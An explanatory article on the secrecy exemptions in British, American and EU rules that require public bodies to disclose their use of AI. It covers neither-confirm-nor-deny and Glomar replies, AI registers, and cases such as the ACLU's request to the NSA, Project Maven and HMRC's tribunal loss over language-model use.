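# Secrecy exemptions in the rules that make governments disclose their use of AI

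## Disclosure duties, secrecy exemptions and refusals to confirm or deny

Secrecy exemptions are provisions of a disclosure law that let a public body withhold information. Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to score benefit claims, screen travellers, match faces and sort tips about crime. Britain, the United States and the European Union have adopted rules that require public bodies to disclose some of this use. Most of the rules exempt national security. Many also exempt policing, border control or fraud detection, where a person can lose their liberty or income because of a wrong output.

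### Three duties and who receives the disclosure

The oldest duty is to answer requests under freedom of information laws, which let anyone ask a public body for information and receive a reply. Britain's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* gives that person a right to be told whether the body holds the information and a separate right to receive it, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Act's regulator, explains in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*. Almost every exemption in the Act has two versions, one for each right. For AI the first right often matters more, because a police force that confirms it holds the manual for a face-matching program also reveals that it has the program.

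Other rules require public bodies to publish, without waiting for a request, a list of the AI or algorithmic systems they use, known as an AI register. British departments file records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government made mandatory for them in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool, from the pilot stage on, that deals directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions about people. This includes a program that helps customs officers choose whom to search, but not one that sends out internal diary invitations. Anyone can read the records on the government's website. American federal agencies publish a similar list, which they call an inventory.

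The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets up a database of high-risk AI systems, which the Act places under its strictest duties because of how they are used. Providers, which develop a system or have one developed, must register there, as must public bodies that use these systems ("deployers"). According to the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the database's ordinary section should be free and searchable by the public.

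The newest duty is to report failures, and these reports go to fewer people. The EU Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or failure that leads to grave harm, including a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority, the national supervisor, of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or the infringement is widespread. The supervisor passes cases about fundamental rights to the public bodies that protect those rights, and national authorities notify the Commission of every serious incident. The article doesn't require anyone to tell the public or the person harmed. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, lists transparency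 among the purposes that the Commission's draft guidance gives for these reports, but they provide transparency to the public only if a supervisor chooses to share information.

Much of the European scheme has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the core rules for high-risk systems in fields such as policing and migration until 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify these systems as high-risk.

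### Five ways in which secrecy enters

A scope exclusion puts a body or an activity outside a disclosure law. Whoever writes the rule decides this in advance, so the agency never has to claim an exemption. British police forces are an example. When a requester asked for all police submissions to the register, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in its *Response*, listed two and explained that the police are operationally independent and need not file. The requester had no refusal to appeal against because the police had no duty to file. A careful reader of the rule can see that it leaves out the police, but not which police systems would otherwise be on the register.

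An exclusion can also have unclear limits, which in effect lets the agency decide for itself whether it applies. American rules on civilian AI exempt any "national security system", broadly an information system for intelligence, military command, weapons or related purposes. *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Just Security during the Biden administration, called this definition extremely broad and said its unclear limits might take in immigration enforcement as well as military targeting.

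American freedom of information law applies the same device to individual records. Congress excluded three categories of law enforcement and national security records, and an agency that relies on an exclusion sends an ordinary reply, "as if the excluded records did not exist," in the words of a court quoted in the Department of Justice's guide. Agencies that keep such records add a standard notice to all their replies so that none stands out. According to the wording on the archived federal page *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, the notice is no indication that excluded records "do, or do not, exist." A requester who suspects an exclusion can sue, and a federal appeals court has approved private inspection by the judge as the way to settle the matter.

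Section 23 of the British *Freedom of Information Act 2000* is an absolute exemption, so it applies without any weighing of the public interest. It covers information that came from, or relates to, a listed security body, such as the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ or the special forces. Under the ICO's *Section 23* guidance, "relates to" is broad enough to include indirect connections. The body that receives the request decides whether the exemption applies and need not show that disclosure would cause harm. The requester can complain to the ICO and then appeal to a tribunal, but they review only whether the information has the necessary link to a security body. The ICO sometimes decides this from a written explanation by a senior official who has seen the documents. A minister can also sign a certificate confirming the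 link, which is conclusive unless someone successfully appeals against it.

The link must be real. In a case about legal advice on a drone strike in Syria, the Upper Tribunal held that the analysis of whether the strike was lawful could be separated from the rest of the advice and fell outside section 23. The requesters still did not get that analysis because other exemptions applied.

A qualified exemption applies only if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. Section 24 of the British Act protects information not covered by section 23 where secrecy is "required" to safeguard national security. Under the ICO's *Section 24* guidance, "required" means reasonably necessary. The public body again decides first, but here the ICO and the tribunals can review the whole judgment, including the balance of interests. A minister's certificate proves only that the exemption is engaged,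 so the balance can still be challenged. Section 24 places a heavier burden on the government than section 23, though perhaps a lighter one than it sounds. In a case about government instructions for searching airline passengers, a tribunal held that even a low risk of helping an attack on an aircraft weighed very strongly in favour of secrecy, because a successful attack would do so much harm.

Under both exemptions, the public can normally tell that information is missing because the body has to send a refusal notice. But the notice can also reveal whether a security body was involved, since a police force would cite section 23 if one was and section 24 alone if none was. To avoid this, the ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* lets the force cite both "in the alternative" without saying which applies. The ICO's published decision does not reveal it either.

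Removing single fields is the mildest of the five. A department publishes a register entry with some fields left blank or described vaguely. It decides what to withhold by considering how it would respond to a freedom of information request for the full entry. The ATRS policy provides no appeal, although a reader could bring in the ICO by actually making that request. The policy offers a format in which the field reads "EXEMPT: National security", which makes the omission obvious. In most cases, though, it recommends a vaguer description, such as the general type of data instead of the actual datasets, and readers can't easily tell whether the author of a vague description was withholding details or writing in a hurry.

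The last arrangement is the non-public register, a list of systems that agencies must file with a supervisor but that the public cannot read. The EU Act puts high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control on such a list. The legislature decides by field, so no official assesses systems individually. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and designated national authorities have access. Somebody outside the agency therefore knows that the system exists, which a scope exclusion does not guarantee. The public knows that the list exists but knows nothing about its entries.

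### Neither confirm nor deny

A public body that is exempt from the duty to say whether it holds the requested information can reply that it neither confirms nor denies holding it (NCND). Americans call this a Glomar response. In Britain, a body can give this reply under an absolute or a qualified exemption, and its use is not limited to national security. The ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny?* also allows it where merely confirming that the body holds the information could impair law enforcement.

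A "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) reply only works if bodies also give it when they do not hold the information requested. In a 2012 case that the ICO cites, a British tribunal said that if NCND were unavailable for information that a body does not hold, there would be "little point in it", because a refusal would reveal that the body held the information.

Suppose that three of ten agencies use a certain face-matching tool. An observer who knows the number but not the names gives each agency a 30% probability of being a user, then asks all ten whether they use it. The three users always refuse to answer, so how much a refusal reveals depends only on how often the other seven refuse. If each of them refuses with probability *q*, the probability that a refusing agency is a user is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

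| What the seven non-users do | Probability that a refusing agency is a user | Harmless truthful answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| All say "no" (*q* = 0) | 100% | 0 |
| Each refuses half the time (*q* = 0.5) | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), about 46% | 3.5 on average |
| All refuse (*q* = 1) | 30% | 7 |

If every agency refuses to confirm or deny that it uses the tool, an observer learns nothing about which ones do. As the right-hand column shows, seven agencies do not use the tool and could have said so without harming themselves, but the people they deal with never hear this from them.

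Partial refusal gives less protection when requests are repeated. If non-users toss a fresh coin every year to decide whether to refuse, and nobody's use of the tool changes, an agency that has refused four years running is a user with a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁴), about 87%. The ICO gives a similar example. Every year someone asks the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for information about a certain organisation's links with terrorism, and for three years it replies that it holds none. In the fourth year it has a report from MI5. A sudden refusal would reveal the investigation, so the ministry needed to refuse from the start.

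Each frank answer exposes the users more than the one before. If one of the seven non-users says "no" and the other nine agencies refuse to answer, the probability that any given one of the nine is a user rises from 30% to 33%. It reaches 50% after four frank answers and 75% after six, and the seventh exposes all three users. An agency that wants to be open can fairly say that its own honesty does little damage, but the users can fairly reply that they would be exposed if every non-user reasoned that way.

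The US Department of Justice has acknowledged a drawback of Glomar responses when people ask an agency for records about themselves. To hide the few who are under secret investigation, the agency would have to give a Glomar response to everyone, although any one requester is extremely unlikely to be a target. The department presents the statutory exclusions as the solution, because they let the agency answer everyone normally. People who are not under investigation then avoid a cryptic letter, but the few who are receive a reply that omits existing records. This is arguably worse than a refusal, since after a refusal they would at least know that there may be something to contest.

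British law sets some limits on NCND replies. A body has to explain to the ICO what run of similar requests it expects, and cannot refuse automatically whenever a question touches on security. It must also be a body that might plausibly hold the information. A parish council, for example, can safely say that it has no file on an assassination plot. In a 2016 case about Cabinet records, the Upper Tribunal held that in the public interest test for a qualified exemption, a body defending an NCND reply may rely only on the harm of confirming or denying that it holds the information, not on the harm of releasing the contents. By that reasoning, an agency could not justify refusing to say whether it has a fraud model by pointing to what criminals would do with the source code.

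Challenges to NCND replies have had mixed results. The campaign group Privacy International (2018) asked police forces about IMSI catchers, devices that pose as phone masts to identify and track nearby phones. The ICO rejected the NCND replies for legislation, codes of practice and marketing material, but accepted them for contracts and internal policy guidance, the papers most likely to show which forces had bought the devices. More recently, according to the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, a tribunal overruled the ICO, which had supported a hospital trust in Bolton that would not say whether it held a consultants' review of its management. A trade journal had already written about the review.

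Press coverage does not always defeat a refusal to confirm or deny. London's Metropolitan Police refused to say whether it held old Special Branch files on a far-right party, and the requester pointed to a BBC documentary in which former officers had discussed infiltrating the party. The Upper Tribunal sided with the police in 2021, citing "a qualitative difference between credible third party information and official confirmation." The same reasoning would probably apply to a leaked contract for an AI system.

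### The case for secrecy and the basic objection to it

The most familiar reason for secrecy is that people whom a system is meant to catch will change their behaviour to evade it if they learn how it works. The ATRS policy includes a model entry that withholds information on a tool's datasets because their contents could show malicious actors how to "evade/game the tool". British prosecutors make a related argument about extradition, where telling the wrong person that a request exists would tip them off to leave the country. The argument is strong for the details of an AI system, because a fraudster who knows which fields raise a risk score can fill them in differently. It is much weaker as a reason to hide that a system exists, since most people who cheat on a benefit claim or a tax return already assume that somebody runs checks.

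Governments have a better reason to hide whether a system exists when the answer would expose gaps in their capabilities. In 2014 a tribunal considered a request to the Ministry of Defence for a list of technologically advanced weapons that it might or might not have. According to the ICO, the tribunal found that either answer would help an enemy, because a yes would prompt countermeasures and a no would reassure the enemy that none were needed. The ICO applied similar reasoning to technology much closer to everyday AI when a requester asked whether Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, used visual analytics software with the cameras at Edinburgh Waverley station. The regulator accepted that a yes or a no could help someone planning an attack to judge the station's strengths and weak points. It did not ask for evidence of an immediate threat, a standard low enough that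 a great many cameras in public places could meet it.

Another argument for secrecy, the "mosaic" argument, is that items of little or no use on their own gain significance when someone combines them. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, described this as a basic precept of intelligence gathering. London's police used it to withhold a single figure, the yearly cost of protecting the royal family, arguing that terrorists could compare it with published figures and work out which members were more vulnerable. An AI register seems an obvious target for the same argument because it gathers suppliers, data sources and purposes in one place.

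Jameel Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepted the point as fact but noted that governments usually use it to argue for a particular conclusion. That argument has no clear limit, because any fragment might complete somebody's picture. In national security cases, only the adversary may hold the other fragments, so an outsider cannot check the claim. The ICO concedes that this can make the exemption hard to justify, but insists that the body must still explain how harm could follow. The mosaic argument seems most persuasive when an official can at least name the kind of fragment that would complete the picture, as the police did with the royal budget.

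One objection to this secrecy is that people cannot contest a system they do not know exists. A traveller who is searched at every airport can complain about the searches but, unless they know a model was involved, cannot argue that it confused two names or learned from bad data. Just Security made this point about American watchlists, border screening and surveillance, where those affected often have little direct knowledge of the systems and so little chance of redress. Official paperwork can also mislead them. The FBI uses AI to process and score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment for that system did not mention AI.

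British tribunals have recognised this problem. In the airline case, the requester argued against "secret law", because obstructing the searches was a crime but passengers could not read the instructions behind them. The tribunal accepted the argument as valid but found that the danger to aircraft outweighed it. An NCND reply makes the problem worse because the reviewer may know as little as the requester. The ICO expects to decide most such complaints without learning whether the information exists. It assesses the reasons for silence about a hypothetical system, so if a real one is making mistakes, nobody in the proceedings has examined it.

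## American intelligence agencies: requests for records on AI

The public inventory of American federal AI leaves out the intelligence agencies, so anyone who wants to know how they use AI generally has to request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Agencies sometimes delay without making a decision, sometimes admit they have the records but withhold them under an exemption, and sometimes give a Glomar response, refusing to say whether they have any. In the best-known requests about AI, agencies have delayed their decisions or withheld records. The main rulings on Glomar responses concern drones, a detention camp and surveillance, but courts would apply the same rules to requests about AI.

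### The ACLU's request to the NSA

On 7 March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, requested records about AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It sent the same letter to the NSA, to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, and to the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Rather and Toomey, two of the ACLU's lawyers, wrote that the public knew little beyond a few general uses of AI, such as processing human language, searching networks for cyber threats and monitoring the NSA's own analysts.

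The ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2024) asked for an October 2022 report in which two inspectors general evaluated the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence. It also asked for every roadmap, plan, study and inventory on the subject since January 2023, and every assessment of the risks to privacy and civil rights since January 2022. NSA leaders had already spoken publicly about several of these documents. General Paul Nakasone, then the director, had mentioned a completed AI roadmap, a five-year plan and a 60-day study of generative AI. Congress had also ordered a roadmap that would identify the AI systems already in use, which would make it the closest thing to an AI register for signals intelligence.

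FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to respond, and 10 more in unusual circumstances. The NSA and ODNI acknowledged the request within eight days but refused to expedite it. The inspector general agreed to expedite it but warned that the office might miss the deadline. On 25 April 2024 the ACLU sued in a federal court in New York. According to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), no agency had released any records or explained why it was withholding them.

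The suit therefore began over delay. No agency had yet claimed an exemption or given a Glomar response, so the court had no argument for secrecy to rule on. A court can order a late agency to search for records and process the request, but any dispute about what the agency may keep secret comes afterwards.

The case was probably still open in June 2025, 15 months after the request. *Parties* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported on two suits, one about the NSA's AI and one about the Defense Department's. The parties had told their courts that they were negotiating over the requests or that the agencies had begun to produce records. The ACLU's case page (2024) lists no released documents, but the group last updated it in May 2024, so it is poor evidence of whether the NSA has released any since.

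Some of the delay comes from ordinary problems with workload and staffing. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, received 77,423 requests in the 2025 financial year, a quarter more than the year before, and processed about 7,000 fewer than it received. Its FOIA offices also lost or replaced 37% of their staff. The government-wide backlog reached a record that year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. But delay matters more to a requester when the subject is AI. If the NSA released its 2023 study of generative AI tomorrow, readers would learn what the agency thought about models it has presumably long since replaced.

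### How a court reviews withheld records

If the NSA refuses, it will probably cite two of FOIA's nine exemptions. Exemption 1 protects classified information. To classify information, an official with the authority to do so must have decided that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The exemption is absolute, meaning that judges do not weigh the public interest against that damage.

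Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret. Courts mainly ask whether such a statute exists and whether it covers the records. The FBI successfully relied on the National Security Act of 1947 in one case, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2024). The NSA has an even broader statute of its own, a 1959 law that protects information about its activities. In March 2026 a judge ruled that an amendment to the CIA's governing statute applied retroactively and let the agency broadly protect its internal operations, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a set of case summaries.

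The agency has to justify its refusal, normally in an affidavit, a sworn statement by an official. A judge can rule for the agency on the affidavit alone if it gives reasonably specific detail and if neither contrary evidence nor signs of bad faith seriously undermine it. The justification only has to be "logical or plausible", and in national security cases judges also defer to the government's predictions of harm.

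When an agency admits that it has records, it often supplies a *Vaughn* index, an itemised list of the withheld documents or passages with the exemption claimed for each and the reason. The requester can then argue about particular items without having read them. The judge can also inspect the documents in private, which makes them closed material, since the requester doesn't see them. Private inspection can help either side. The Department of Justice's *Haleem v. DOD* (2024) describes a case in which the inspection confirmed the Defense Department's account of every page. In a 2026 case about a background check system for gun purchases, a judge read two documents that the government had described as confidential legal advice and found no confidential advice in them.

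In a suit over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to drone operations, the affidavit was too thin. In March 2018 Sam Biddle, a journalist at the news site The Intercept, asked for records of the programme's use of Google technology. The Intercept (2019) reported that a Google sales executive had already worried that FOIA might expose the work and wanted to keep the company "under the radar". The department found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them, citing Exemption 3 together with a statute on "critical infrastructure security information". The statute's examples of such information include pipelines, explosives and assessments of weak points at military bases. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Milner v. Department of Defense*, that statute requires the department to weigh the public interest, so it works more like a qualified exemption.

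Biddle sued in 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2024), Judge Timothy Kelly found that the department had offered "a few short paragraphs" of generalities about the 5,000 pages, and two sentences on whether it could release any part of them. The department had argued that the records would expose its "approach to artificial intelligence development and implementation", but the judge observed that people do not usually call an approach infrastructure. The department had also warned that an adversary would learn its capabilities, but the statute protects only vulnerabilities.

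Kelly did not order the department to release anything, but six and a half years after the request, Biddle had won the right to a better explanation. Kelly let the department try again to justify withholding the records, told it to raise all its exemptions at once, and noted that it could submit further affidavits or other material to him privately. The ruling is still useful to anyone seeking AI records because it rejects the idea that a department can withhold a whole file by treating AI in general as infrastructure.

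Through a later lawsuit over Defense Department AI, The Intercept, helped by the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained more than 400 pages about military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), each contract was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to advise the military on its AI strategy as well as build prototypes. Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, the department blacked out the descriptions of products that it added later. It also blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of February 2026. Some of that section might help an enemy, for instance if it describes who can access the system and how, but it seems unlikely that every line would. Outsiders need the section to judge whether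 anyone supervises the software properly.

Redaction also made it impossible for readers to settle a dispute about the documents themselves. One document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would seldom turn down a military user's request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later wrote that it was not the final version. OpenAI maintained that it had rejected the wording. The February contract has a section under the same heading, but the department redacted all the text beneath it, so readers cannot check OpenAI's denial, although a judge could do so quickly by inspecting the unredacted page.

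### When the agency will not say whether records exist

Glomar responses take their name from *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976). The CIA had refused to say whether it had records about the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship it was using to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Admitting that it had any records would have linked the ship to the CIA. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that an agency could refuse in this way if it justified the refusal in an affidavit.

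When an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, it does not give the judge a *Vaughn* index, because an index would reveal that they do, and there are no acknowledged documents to inspect. The agency's affidavit must show that answering yes or no would itself reveal something an exemption protects. It usually also explains why the agency must refuse consistently.

In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld Glomar responses from six agencies under Exemption 1, in an opinion by Millett (2025) in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*. The Project, a non-profit group, had asked the agencies for records of the "upstreaming" and "unmasking" of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. Upstreaming is the collection of messages as they cross the internet's main cables, and unmasking is when officials ask for the name of an American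 whom an intelligence report has kept anonymous.

The group argued that the agencies should at least have searched their files before refusing. The court held that they need not, because they could never have disclosed the result. The official who signs the affidavit may therefore not know whether any records exist. The group also pointed out that nobody had marked the supposed secret as classified or set a date for declassifying it. Millett replied that an official can classify a fact that appears in no document, in which case there is nothing to mark. ODNI had once released a list of officials who asked to unmask Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, but this did not help the group's case, because an agency that discloses one thing about a subject may still withhold others.

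The group's last argument matters most for AI. It claimed that its request also covered general policy documents, such as a guide to unmasking members of Congress, whose existence could hardly be secret. The court did not rule on whether an agency could refuse to confirm that such a document exists, because it found that the group's request, as worded, asked only about named people. Someone who asks whether an NSA model has flagged a particular traveller can therefore expect a Glomar response and will very probably lose in court. A request for the NSA's rules on testing its models is more likely to succeed, because the agency would have to explain how merely admitting that it has such rules could damage national security.

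Judges occasionally test a Glomar response through private review. In March 2026 a federal judge in western New York refused to withdraw an order for such a review in *Pickering v. CIA*, where the agency would not say whether a certain FBI form existed. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge changed the procedure so that the review would not reveal whether the form existed. This approach seems well suited to AI systems, since the judge can learn whether there is anything to hide without the answer becoming public.

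### Official acknowledgement

Once an agency has officially acknowledged a fact, it cannot keep that fact secret under FOIA. Courts apply this rule strictly, requiring that the earlier disclosure be official and documented, match the information requested, and be at least as specific. To use this rule against a Glomar response, the requester must show that the agency has in effect already admitted that records exist.

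In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the ACLU overcame the CIA's blanket refusal to say whether it had records on the use of drones to kill people. The CIA had argued that any answer would reveal whether it was interested in drone strikes at all. By then, President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had publicly defended the strikes, and a CIA director, Leon Panetta, had discussed their precision. They had not said that the CIA flew the drones, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that, after such statements, it was neither logical nor plausible to claim that admitting an interest would reveal anything new. Later rulings still let the CIA withhold almost all of the records.

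In *Connell v. CIA* (2024), by contrast, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency. James Connell, a lawyer for a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, asked in 2017 for records on the CIA's "operational control" of Camp VII, the part of the prison where his client was held. According to the ACLU's *Appeals Court Allows CIA to Continue Abusing Glomar Responses to Evade Accountability*, the agency produced three records, withheld a fourth and gave a Glomar response for anything else. Connell's evidence of CIA control included a Senate report on torture. The agency had vetted the report before publication, but the court still found no official acknowledgement. It also found it plausible that an answer could reveal a secret connection between the CIA and the camp.

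Connell's lawyers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They objected that the appeals court ignores all evidence that does not come from the agency itself, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*. They have a point, because contrary evidence is supposed to be able to defeat an affidavit, and a court that considers only the agency's own statements excludes most of the evidence a requester could find. The Supreme Court declined the case on 30 June 2025, so the D.C. Circuit's rule stands.

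A serious argument for the rule is that official confirmation removes any doubt a foreign government has about a newspaper story on a secret programme. If leaks counted as acknowledgement, any employee with a grievance could in effect declassify a programme. British judges reasoned similarly about the Metropolitan Police's old files. But the argument weakens as the outside evidence gets stronger, and a Senate report that the CIA vetted is about as strong as such evidence can be.

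### Who can acknowledge an AI system

Under this rule, a contractor's announcement would not normally defeat a Glomar response. In February 2026, OpenAI published a blog post defending its agreement to supply the military's classified networks. If somebody asked the CIA for its records on OpenAI's models, that post would not oblige the CIA to admit having any, because OpenAI cannot make an official disclosure for the agency and the post concerned a different customer. Contractors also have a commercial incentive to exaggerate who uses their products, so courts have some reason to be cautious. The result might differ if the agency had issued the announcement jointly with the company.

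Leaks are no more effective. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model to identify targets in Iran. However credible the report is, a court would not count it as an acknowledgement by Central Command unless an official source confirmed it.

A statement by another agency usually doesn't stop an agency from refusing to answer either. In the surveillance case, the State Department noted that the government had officially acknowledged upstream collection only by the NSA, so the other five agencies could still refuse to say whether they did it. If the Defense Department admitted to using a particular AI model, the CIA could likewise refuse to say whether it used that model. The president is an exception, because the drone ruling treated statements by Obama, and by an adviser speaking on his instructions, as official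 acknowledgments for the CIA.

An agency's own public statements can limit what it may refuse to confirm, but they are often too general to reveal much. In September 2026, the NSA's cybersecurity chief described AI tools that can speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). After that, the NSA could hardly refuse to say whether it uses AI. It could still refuse to say whether a model helps choose whom to put under surveillance, because that question is more specific than the chief's remark about faster analysis.

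The ACLU's request to the NSA is well designed for this rule. It names documents that the agency's director and deputy director had described, and gives the dates of their remarks, so a Glomar response about the 60-day study would be very hard to defend. A Glomar response to the request for privacy risk assessments would be easier to defend, since the ACLU quotes no official who has said that the NSA wrote any. Even a clear acknowledgement covers only the existence of a study, and the NSA can still withhold the contents under Exemptions 1 and 3.

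### Law enforcement techniques

Agencies with no classified information can still withhold records under Exemption 7(E). It covers law enforcement records that would disclose techniques or procedures for investigations and prosecutions, and guidelines whose release could help people get around the law. For police and immigration AI, it may matter more than Exemption 1, which covers classified information, because the relevant files are often unclassified.

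How much harm the agency must show depends on the court. The federal appeals court for several Midwestern states requires an "actual expectation of harm". Judges in Washington, D.C., where requesters bring many of these suits, require less. In March 2026 one of them accepted that the government had shown "logically" how disclosing details of prisoner transport might create a risk that people would circumvent the law.

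Rulings on immigration databases give some idea of how judges would treat requests for records on an algorithm. In *JG Law v. Department of State*, in March 2026, a judge let the government withhold law enforcement database codes from immigration records. But later that month, in *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, another judge found that the agency had failed to explain why it was withholding technical information about its enforcement databases. The requester wanted data dictionaries, which explain what each field in a database means. An outsider would need similar documents to work out which factors a risk-scoring model uses.

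The *Haleem* case suggests that the exemption could cover such a model almost completely. The judge upheld the Defense Department's refusal because the pages showed what information it gathers about suspicious activity and how it evaluates that information. Any risk score depends on the same two things, so an agency could use the same reasoning to withhold a model's inputs, weights and thresholds. The danger of evasion would justify withholding some of these. The reasoning fits error rates and test results much less well, because knowing that a model often confuses people with similar names helps an innocent traveller more than a smuggler. In *Jewell v. DHS*, a 2026 case about records of a criminal investigation, a Wisconsin judge doubted the premise that criminals read such documents to learn how to avoid detection.

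## The British tax authority's refusal to say whether it used AI

In August 2025 a British tribunal rejected the argument that tax fraudsters would benefit from merely learning whether officials held information about their use of AI. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had given a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) reply to questions about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in its checks on research and development (R&D) tax relief. The relief lowers a company's tax bill or pays it cash if it carries out qualifying research. The cash payments attract criminals, so HMRC had a real reason to guard against fraud.

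### Two admissions and a reversal

Thomas Elsbury, who founded a business specialising in R&D claims, sent his six-part request on 14 December 2023. According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), he asked what HMRC's R&D compliance team used language models for, how it chose them, how it protected taxpayers' data, whether anyone had studied the effects on accuracy, what rules governed human oversight, and what the team planned to do next.

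Elsbury had seen letters from HMRC with American spellings and em dashes, which he took as signs of AI. Some of the letters sounded convincing but did not fit the facts of the claims they addressed. He wondered whether officers were typing prompts such as "reject with reasons" and entering companies' confidential research into commercial chatbots that might train on it.

On 8 January 2024 HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, citing section 31(1)(d) of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the assessment and collection of tax. Elsbury asked for an internal review. HMRC took more than three months to complete it and sent him the result on 24 May, only after he had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). HMRC gave him links to published material on the government's approach to generative AI but otherwise upheld its refusal, having by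 then told him twice that it held the information.

In September 2024 HMRC told the ICO that its reply had been "incorrect" and that it should have relied on section 31(3), which lets a public body refuse to say whether it holds information if confirming or denying this would harm tax collection or another interest listed in section 31.

The ICO accepted this on 11 November. Its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) recorded a breach of the Act because HMRC had first said that it held the information and only later refused to say whether it did. The ICO wrote that it "has not sought to establish" whether HMRC held anything, although it had HMRC's two earlier statements on file.

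### The prejudice test

Section 31 is a qualified exemption, and it applies only if an answer would cause "prejudice", meaning harm. British tribunals test this in three steps:

1. The body identifies an interest that the exemption protects and that an answer could harm.
2. It shows a causal link between the answer and the harm, which must be "real, actual or of substance".
3. It shows how likely the harm is. If it says that harm "would" follow, it has to show that this is more likely than not. If it says only that harm "would be likely" to follow, a very significant and weighty chance is enough, even if the odds are below 50%.

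When a public body neither confirms nor denies that it holds information, all three steps concern only the harm of confirming or denying this, not the harm of releasing the documents.

HMRC passed the first step because Elsbury accepted that tax collection was a protected interest. The ICO thought HMRC had passed the other two as well. It reasoned that confirming the use of AI would prompt fraudsters to explore the measures used to catch them, and that denying it would encourage them because they had no such measures to fear. The Ministry of Defence had made the same two-sided argument about its list of advanced weapons. The ICO accepted the higher level of likelihood, that an answer would more probably than not damage tax collection, based on HMRC's written arguments, some of them confidential.

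The First-tier Tribunal found that HMRC had supplied arguments but no evidence. It agreed with Elsbury that nobody had shown a causal link between answering him and more fraud, and it called the supposed risk "unsubstantiated and unevidenced". HMRC therefore failed at the second step, and without a causal link there was no likelihood to assess at the third.

HMRC's published arguments had another weakness, which the open part of the judgment does not discuss. Most of them concerned the harm from releasing information, rather than the harm from confirming that HMRC held it. HMRC warned against "releasing details about HMRC's projects, processes and technologies" and against "releasing the data requested". These warnings do little to explain why a fraudster would gain from learning that HMRC has a policy on human oversight, one of the six things Elsbury had asked about. HMRC gave a single NCND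 reply to all six parts of the request, although some had very little to do with catching fraudsters.

The tribunal found a further legal error in HMRC's change of position. HMRC had twice confirmed that it held the information, so it could not credibly refuse to say whether it did. The panel compared the attempt to "trying to force the genie back in its bottle". *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), a summary by the technology law society SCL, presents this as a rule that no public body can switch to refusing to confirm or deny after a clear confirmation. The panel's wording is more closely tied to HMRC's conduct. This ground is of little use to most requesters, because a careful agency will refuse to confirm or deny from the start.

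### Whether silence serves the public

A body that passes the prejudice test must still show that the public interest favours secrecy. If the interests are evenly balanced, the requester wins. The tribunal also weighed the public interest, in case it was wrong about the law.

Both sides accepted that the public has an interest in protecting public money from fraud and in knowing how government uses AI, which the ICO itself treats as a priority because of the risks to individuals. They disagreed about the effect of refusing to say whether the tax authority used AI. The ICO argued that ambiguity makes it harder for fraudsters "to be confident about their chances of success" and so strongly deters them. It added that fraud also damages public trust because it leaves less money for public services.

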